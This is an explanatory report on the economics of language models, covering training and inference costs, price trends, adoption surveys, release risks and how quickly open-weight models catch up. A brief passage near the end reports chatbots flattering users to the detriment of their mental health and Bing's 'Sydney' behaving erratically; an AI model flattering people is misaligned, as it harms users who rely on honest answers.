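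Scaling laws made such sums easier to justify. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as computation grows. Developers can use it to estimate the result of a large run before paying for it, and to divide the budget between model size and training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio (*D* = 20*N*), the computation required is *C* = 120*N*², so a computing budget 100 times as large should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

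Microsoft AI used this approach to plan its run. It trained a "ladder" of models of increasing size, starting with 365 million active weights. It kept a design change only if it had enough evidence from several sizes that the change helped, because many improvements shrink or disappear in larger models. It then used its scaling estimates to help determine how large a cluster it needed. Microsoft trained the final model on about 865 tokens per active weight, well above the 100 to 200 that it considers close to optimal for training. The extra training cost more but produced a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

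Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but investors need a product that people will pay for. Models with lower loss are usually more useful, but this isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, disappointed many users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Scaling laws can also be wrong about details. Following the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 meant training large models on too little text, but the rule correctly predicted that larger runs would keep improving, which mattered more to a company deciding whether to build a data centre.

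### Why costs fell and spending rose

Training a model to a fixed level of ability has become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73 in three hours on eight H100s. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported that the company had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOPs, for roughly $500,000. The run used about half as much computation as GPT-3. At Magic's prices, the computation used for GPT-3 would cost about $1 million, compared with at least $4.6 million in 2020.

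Pilz and colleagues explain with a simple model why spending rose at the same time. If *i* is the investment in dollars, the performance *p* of the trained model is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better methods. An improvement in either lets a developer reach the same performance for less money, or higher performance for the same money. A company that wants to offer the best model will choose higher performance. If it expects a better model to earn more, it also has reason to invest more, because each dollar now achieves more.

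The growth rates show how strong this incentive was. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.4 per year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 per year. Spending on a run must therefore have almost tripled each year, even though each operation became cheaper.

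Companies chose this growth, and they can pause it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips. Another was that, for a time, further training in reasoning brought similar improvements for much less money than a larger pre-training run.

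## What measurements of running models show about price

A developer pays for a training run once, but someone has to pay for chip time every time the model answers. The transformer's parallel design helps with only part of answering, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Suppose a user sends Llama 3.1 405B a 10,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. The model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, so the provider spreads them over 16 H100 chips.

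The chips first process the prompt, a step called prefill. All 10,000 tokens are already available, so the chips can read the weights once and apply them to many tokens together, as in the forward pass of training. Prefill takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly one second at half the chips' peak rate.

Decoding comes next, and each new token needs another pass through all the layers. For each pass, the chips have to read all 810 gigabytes again. Together they can read 53.6 trillion bytes per second, so a pass takes at least 15 milliseconds and the answer takes about 7.6 seconds. The arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 per cent of that time. The prompt is 20 times as long as the answer, but the model processes it in about an eighth of the time. This is one reason providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

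### The key-value store

To write token 10,001, the model has to compare it with all the tokens before it. The keys and values of those earlier tokens never change, because the causal mask prevents them from depending on anything later. The software therefore stores them instead of computing them again. For each token, this store (usually called the KV cache) takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

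Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. For every token, the model stores one key and one value per key-value head in each layer, and the head size is the length of each key or value. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, one conversation needs 68 gigabytes, most of the memory of an H100. The chips also have to read all the stored keys and values to generate each new token.

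An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, needs much less memory. One with 126 layers of 16,384 units, the same width as Llama, would store two numbers per unit. That takes 8.3 megabytes, as much as Llama stores for 16 tokens, and doesn't grow even after 100,000 tokens. Newer recurrent networks store more. One with the same number of layers, 128 heads per layer and a 128 × 128 matrix per head would need 528 megabytes, as much as Llama stores for about 1,000 tokens, so it would save memory only on texts longer than that.

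Beck and colleagues measured the effect on a single GPU with one request at a time. With short prompts, transformers and xLSTM models of the same size were about equally fast. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the xLSTM models produced their first token 30 to 50 per cent sooner. The largest xLSTM then generated each later token faster than even the smallest transformer. These transformers used an older design with separate keys and values for every head, so a current transformer would probably do better.

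The transformer, though easier to train, is therefore at a disadvantage when generating long texts, which is one reason some developers now use recurrent layers for most of a model.

### Serving many requests together

Providers reduce the cost of decoding mainly by batching, which means writing the next token for many users in the same pass. The chips then read the weights once for the whole batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives a formula for a model's output layer that also works for the rest of the weights:

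time per token = (1/*B*) × max(*M* / *r*, *B* × *F* / *p*)

*B* is the number of requests in the batch, *M* is the size of the weights in bytes, and *r* is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. *F* is the number of operations per token, and *p* is the number of operations the chips can do per second. Each request here adds one token to the batch, and doubling the batch halves the cost per token up to the H100's threshold of about 300 tokens.

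The formula leaves out the key-value store, which differs for each user. The following estimates for Llama 3.1 405B include it and assume 16 H100s at $2 per chip-hour.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens in each request | Time per pass | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 15.1 ms | $134 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 16.3 ms | $2.27 |
| 256 | 2,000 | 20.0 ms | $0.70 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 22.8 ms | $25 |

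Processing requests in batches of 64 makes each token 59 times cheaper than processing them one at a time, while each user waits only 8 per cent longer per token. Long texts undo much of this saving. At 100,000 tokens, each request needs 52 gigabytes for its keys and values, so only about nine requests fit in memory alongside the model's weights.

These are minimum costs because they assume that the chips read memory at full speed, lose no time exchanging results and always have enough requests to fill a batch. An organisation that runs an open-weight model for a few employees may not have that many requests, and could pay far more per token than a busy provider charges.

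Prices for open-weight models are fairly close to such estimates. Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared a more detailed cost model with 2024 prices for two smaller Llama models. The fastest provider other than Groq, which uses its own custom chips, charged 20 cents per million tokens for the model with 8 billion weights and 90 cents for the one with 70 billion. Both prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

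### Other ways to lower the cost

Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads per layer, and each group of 16 shares the same keys and values. Without sharing, the stored keys and values would take up 16 times as much memory, or over a terabyte for one conversation of maximum length. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values instead, storing 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, about a seventh of what Llama uses.

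Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only a few experts per token, but they need larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, so in a batch of 300 tokens each expert processes about nine. The provider needs a batch of about 9,600 tokens to give each expert 300, so this design is most economical for services with many users.

Speculative decoding makes some of the writing parallel again. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens, say four. The large model checks all four in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The same pass also provides one token from the large model. If it accepts each guess with probability *a*, the average number of new tokens per pass is

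(1 − *a*⁵) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8, that is 3.4 tokens instead of one. The usual rule for accepting guesses leaves the probabilities of the large model's answers unchanged. But rejected guesses waste arithmetic, so the method helps less when a large batch already keeps the chips busy.

Providers can also store the weights less precisely. At one byte per weight instead of two, Llama's weights fit on eight H100s and each pass reads half as many bytes of weights, though rounding can make the answers slightly worse.

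Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) names speculative decoding and a compressed key-value store among the reasons for falling prices, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI studied how fast the price per token fell for models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it kept only the models that were cheaper than every earlier model with at least that score, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices over time. Depending on the benchmark and the score, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. For example, matching GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and 7 cents in October 2024. But the study used only 36 different prices, and some of the lines may have been fitted to as few as four points. It also left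 out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included those models by calculating the cost of the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted the formula

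log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + β₂*t*

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *t* is time in years. β₂ shows how fast the cost changes for a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, the cost fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the result is also compatible with no fall at all.

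*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, found that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) puts this at four times the rate of decline for DNA sequencing. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) repeats an example from the benchmark study, in which answering a GPQA Diamond question at 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026.

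Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly than Roodman found. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores. In 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10 per cent per year, while the price for the same quality roughly halved. One likely reason for the slower decline is that most buyers do not use the cheapest model for each score.

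Zhu also found that the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Developers sometimes train on test questions, by accident or otherwise, which raises scores without making a model more useful. Removing the benchmarks with signs of this hardly changed the models' ranking, but it shifted the estimated annual price change by two thirds. The other studies also rely on benchmarks, so their figures may be just as sensitive.

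| Study | Measure | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token, cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test, best-value models | about 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for quality | about 2-fold |

*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate expenses. The average price its customers paid per token also fell, by 41 per cent between March and September 2026. Part of this may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

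### What caused the fall

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins. The researchers then divided out the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given chip performance falls by 30 per cent per year. They attributed the rest to algorithms. Their published figures give these annual factors:

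| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The figure of about three for algorithms is what remains after accounting for the other two factors, so it includes everything else, such as better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better serving software. The 90 per cent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The figure applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models in the sample, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond may not have fallen at all.

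The hardware figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent per year since 2023, which would barely change the remainder. But that estimate covers computing performance, and decoding depends more on how fast chips can read memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If hardware for running models improves faster than raw computing power, some of the gain credited to algorithms comes from better chips.

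None of these studies reports a separate share for distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) groups it with overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text, as Microsoft did with MAI-Base-1. Both use extra computation in training to reduce the computation needed to run the model. The paper cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can reduce running computation about tenfold. Parallel training can therefore make answers cheaper, even though it doesn't speed up decoding, because a developer that can train cheaply can afford to overtrain a small model. Epoch AI points out that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere, so the saving may be smaller in practice than on tests.

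Competition seems to have mattered more in 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply while GPU rental prices rose, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If providers are accepting losses to win customers, some of these price cuts may not last.

### Cost per token and cost per task

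The bill for a task can rise even when the price per token falls, because models now use many more tokens per task. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps, and agents call the model repeatedly. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If the price per token fell by two-thirds, a task done by an agent would still cost 1.7 to 10 times as much as one done by a chatbot at the old price.

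An agent usually sends the growing record of its work with each call. Providers can keep the keys and values from the previous call and charge less for the repeated tokens, about a tenth of the normal price according to Gundlach and colleagues. These tokens still made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified.

Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best model available at each time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a test of abstract puzzles. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond among best-value models was associated with higher spending per test.

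These results are consistent with the falling price of a fixed level of performance. Newer models often use more tokens because they attempt harder problems or reach higher scores. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a higher bill does not show that the same work has become more expensive.

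Even reasoning has become cheaper for a given level of performance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still only about a third as much.

Business spending in late 2026 also gives little support to the idea that longer answers always cancel out lower prices. Phillips reports that usage surged while spending growth slowed sharply. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told him that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can do much of the work.

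Which price matters for access depends on the ability. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best models keep getting more expensive to run, access to them may become concentrated among users with large budgets. Older abilities, including dangerous ones, get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

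## What surveys and usage records show about the speed of adoption

Lower prices make wide use possible, but users are hard to count. Estimates for the United States in the first half of 2026 range from 31 to 62 per cent of working-age people. Most sources cover generative AI, which includes image generators as well as language models, and their definitions of use differ.

### The claim of 100 million users in two months

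OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Two months later, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Gizmodo reported that UBS's estimate for December was about 57 million. UBS used data from the web traffic company Similarweb, which estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than twice as many as in December.

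Two people with knowledge of the figures told a reporter that the numbers were much lower, with more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Willison (2023) considered these numbers more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic using data from some browser extensions. Different definitions of a user cannot explain the whole gap, since every visitor makes at least one visit.

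The claim that ChatGPT grew at record speed is also doubtful. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* accepts the figure of 100 million users for lack of better data but points out that the game Pokémon GO grew faster. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise a popular chart that compares ChatGPT with older services, partly because Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. The chart also stops after two months. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users.

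### More than a billion users

OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It had planned to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, as Hess (2026) notes in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Growth then sped up. In November, an OpenAI manager said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The company repeated the figure in December and said that more than 100 million of these users, about one in twelve, pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

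A weekly count of ChatGPT users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question and someone who works with it all day. A person with separate work and private accounts may count twice. The count also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models only through another company's product, and everyone who uses only a competitor's chatbot.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in many countries who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft uses anonymised usage data from its own software rather than a survey, and adjusts the data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The world figure rose from 16.3 to 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent,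 and the United States was 21st with 31.3 per cent.

More than five billion people are in that age group, so 17.8 per cent is roughly 950 million. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If both figures were right, few people would use only other chatbots or use ChatGPT less than once a week. OpenAI may be counting some people twice, or Microsoft may be missing many users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's measure omits AI features inside other software and has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China.

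### What the US surveys ask

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter since August 2024 (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*). By May 2026, the share of adults using generative AI had risen from 45 to 62 per cent, and the share of workers using it for their jobs from 33 to 45 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Their figure for adults is twice Microsoft's. The age groups differ slightly, but the larger difference is that the economists ask people about their own use, while Microsoft infers it from software.

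*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) documents a survey that asks workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no minimum frequency, so someone who uses a chatbot once a month can answer yes. The polling company Gallup asks how often people use AI. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports that in early 2026, half of employed adults used AI in their role at least a few times a year, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Daily users were therefore about a quarter of all users. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a similar share. Among people who used AI for any of 11 kinds of work task, 24 per cent had used it every day in the previous week and 30 per cent had not used it that week.

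Online surveys may attract people comfortable with technology. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* used a panel recruited from a random sample of postal addresses. It also cites a Pew Research Center estimate, published in October 2025, that roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job. Bick and colleagues put the share at 41 per cent that November, and Gallup put it at 46 per cent in the last quarter of the year.

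Surveys of firms give lower figures than surveys of workers. About 18 per cent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census data that Allen (2026) compares with other surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. This is compatible with 41 per cent of workers using it, because a shop with three employees counts as much as a company with 100,000 in the firm figure, and people can use a chatbot at work without their employer having adopted one.

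| Source | Sample | Date | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | About 3,500 workers per quarter | May 2026 | Any use for the job | 45% |
| Gallup, in The Common Sense | 23,717 employed adults | Early 2026 | At least a few times a year | 50% |
| Gallup, in The Common Sense | The same | Early 2026 | Daily | 13% |
| Epoch AI | 2,021 adults | March 2026 | Use for work, among AI users with a job | About half |
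| Census data, in Allen | US firms | End of 2025 | Adoption by the firm | 18% |
| Microsoft | Software usage data | Early 2026 | Use of a generative AI product by people aged 15 to 64 | 31.3% |

### The case that deep adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly. But however good a model is, it takes time to turn it into a product, for people to change how they work and, in some cases, for organisations to reorganise around it. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

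Narayanan and Kapoor point out that use was light. The August 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI (the series now gives 45 per cent for that month), but this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The survey also found that adoption was faster than for personal computers, which reached 20 per cent of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, unlike chatbots, and that the comparison ignores hours of use.

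Newer data still show wide but light use. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they regularly used AI to help with. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using it. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks, so use may grow as people gain experience.

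The time workers save with generative AI is also growing from a low level. It reached 2.16 per cent of all work hours in early 2026, up from 1.62 per cent a year earlier, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). That is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (recorded sets of changes to a program). But they worked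 on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, probably because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the use of newly launched ones. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, where the gains might be larger. Even so, nearly three times as many commits had led to only modestly more finished software.

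Product design can remove some barriers quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to switch to reasoning automatically, without users having to learn anything or reorganise their offices.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of adoption more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for an exception if there is a sudden break, such as AI beginning to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly at all. The surveys cannot settle this, because they measure tools that workers choose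 to use, while the dispute is mainly about far more capable systems.

### Misuse can start earlier

A hospital needs approvals, training and new procedures before it can rely on a model, while a criminal needs none of these. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and they base their argument about misuse instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They favour stronger defences, such as better security testing for schools and hospitals.

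Data on average use provide little information about misuse. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users wanted to carry out a serious attack, that would be 1,200 people, too few to show up in any survey. Some attackers would still face delays, because a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out. An attack that uses only software has fewer such obstacles.

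### How much of the speed comes from the transformer

The transformer had been public for more than five years when ChatGPT appeared. Developers could pay to use GPT-3, a large transformer, by 2021, and GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot in June 2022. Neither drew tens of millions of users within weeks, so the architecture alone cannot explain when rapid adoption began.

One change was post-training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, while one also trained on human feedback usually answers it. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. Both models were transformers, so the architecture cannot explain the difference.

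ChatGPT was also free and worked like a messaging app, and its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the 1990s, when going online meant buying an expensive computer and paying for a slow connection. Many people waited years for prices to fall. Competition also contributed, since OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to the news story Willison discusses. Its success reportedly surprised the company.

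These causes are hard to separate because they came together in one product. But the architecture cannot explain why uptake varies widely among people who could use much the same models. Microsoft's figure for uptake in the United Arab Emirates is more than twice its figure for the United States, and in most US occupations some workers use AI while others in the same job do not.

The transformer contributed earlier, by helping developers build a model good enough to attract so many people. A less efficient design might have delayed such a model by years, but a free website would probably have spread it just as quickly once it existed.

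### What fast release changes for risk

When a company releases a model to everyone at once, a flaw that testers missed can reach many people before anyone notices it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If 1.2 billion people then have one conversation each in the first week, about 12,000 of them will receive dangerous advice. A trial release with 300,000 conversations would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing the problem at least once, with about three cases expected.

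Testers also miss flaws that are not rare. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither failure did great harm, but both became obvious only after the public had access.

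Self-driving cars, by contrast, spread slowly. Developers needed more than two decades because each stage of testing could be only somewhat larger than the last without putting too many people at risk. The slow pace let them learn from failures while few of the cars were on the road, but it also delayed whatever benefits the cars bring.

Fast release helps with flaws that are easy to see, because millions of users find them within days and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct it for everyone. Harms that build up slowly are harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the effects of flattering chatbots on some users' mental health, which surprised most observers. If OpenAI had introduced a feature in February 2026 that harmed people only after nine months of use, 900 million weekly users could have had it from the start, and 1.2 billion by the time the first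 cases appeared.

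## How long capabilities stay with the first developer

The developer of a closed model controls who can use its abilities only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, the lag is between three and ten months, much shorter than one would expect from falling training costs alone.

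### The access effect and the performance effect

In Pilz and colleagues' formula *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), better chips and better methods both raise the performance *p* that an investment *i* buys. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more organisations can afford it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

For example, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. This drop in cost illustrates the access effect. A developer who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier, which illustrates the performance effect.

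Better chips and training methods help every developer who can get them, so the leader can stay ahead while its earlier capabilities spread. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run, a smaller developer spends $10 million, and efficiency improves fourfold per year. After one year, the leader's original result costs $25 million. After 20 months it costs about $10 million, and the smaller developer can match it. But by then the leader can spend another $100 million and get a result that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

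Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the developers with the most money and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as the loss on a test text, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in practice. A capability can appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly, so a model that performs only slightly better may be the only one that can do a certain task.

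The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much. The advantage grows if the leader keeps its best methods secret or raises its spending faster than others. It also grows if new methods help most at large scale, as the transformer did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

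### How long catching up should take

If one developer always has *k* times the budget of another, the smaller one reaches the leader's old results after

lag in years = log *k* / log(*e* × *g*)

where *e* is the yearly improvement in efficiency and *g* is the yearly growth of both budgets. Growing budgets shorten the lag because the smaller developer also has more to spend by the time it tries to match an old result. The table shows the lag for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget.

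| Yearly efficiency improvement | Yearly growth of budgets | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | none | 22 months |
| 4-fold | none | 20 months |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 13 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11 months |

The figure of 3.6 combines the two-year doubling of chip price-performance with another rate from Pilz and colleagues, who report that better methods halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months. Language models may have improved at a different rate.

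Even the shortest lag in the table is longer than nearly all the measured lags. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could stay just four months behind if efficiency and budgets together grew a thousandfold per year. At the growth rates in the last row, it would need about 44 per cent of the leader's budget to stay that close.

Two real models show the same discrepancy. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. If better training methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, an 11-fold saving should take more than two years. Epoch AI marks the estimate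 for GPT-5 as speculative, but even if OpenAI used only half the estimated amount, the expected time would be about 19 months.

So followers must have had other help, including published research. A leader runs many failed experiments before it finds a good design, and a follower who reads about the result can skip most of them. Even without a paper, the leader's product shows that an ability is possible and worth pursuing.

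Released weights save the follower even more, because it can start from a finished base model and pay only for further training. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with its own base model for GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two models share the same base, and all of the improvement came from post-training. Anyone with enough chips could have attempted something similar, since the weights of GLM-5.2 were public.

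Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is another possible source of the discrepancy, and the most disputed. Part of it may also come from the measurements, because a developer can catch up on a benchmark without catching up in general.

### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, the average was four months.

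For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

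This rule is lenient because it can count an open-weight model as level with one that scored higher. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the two may count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

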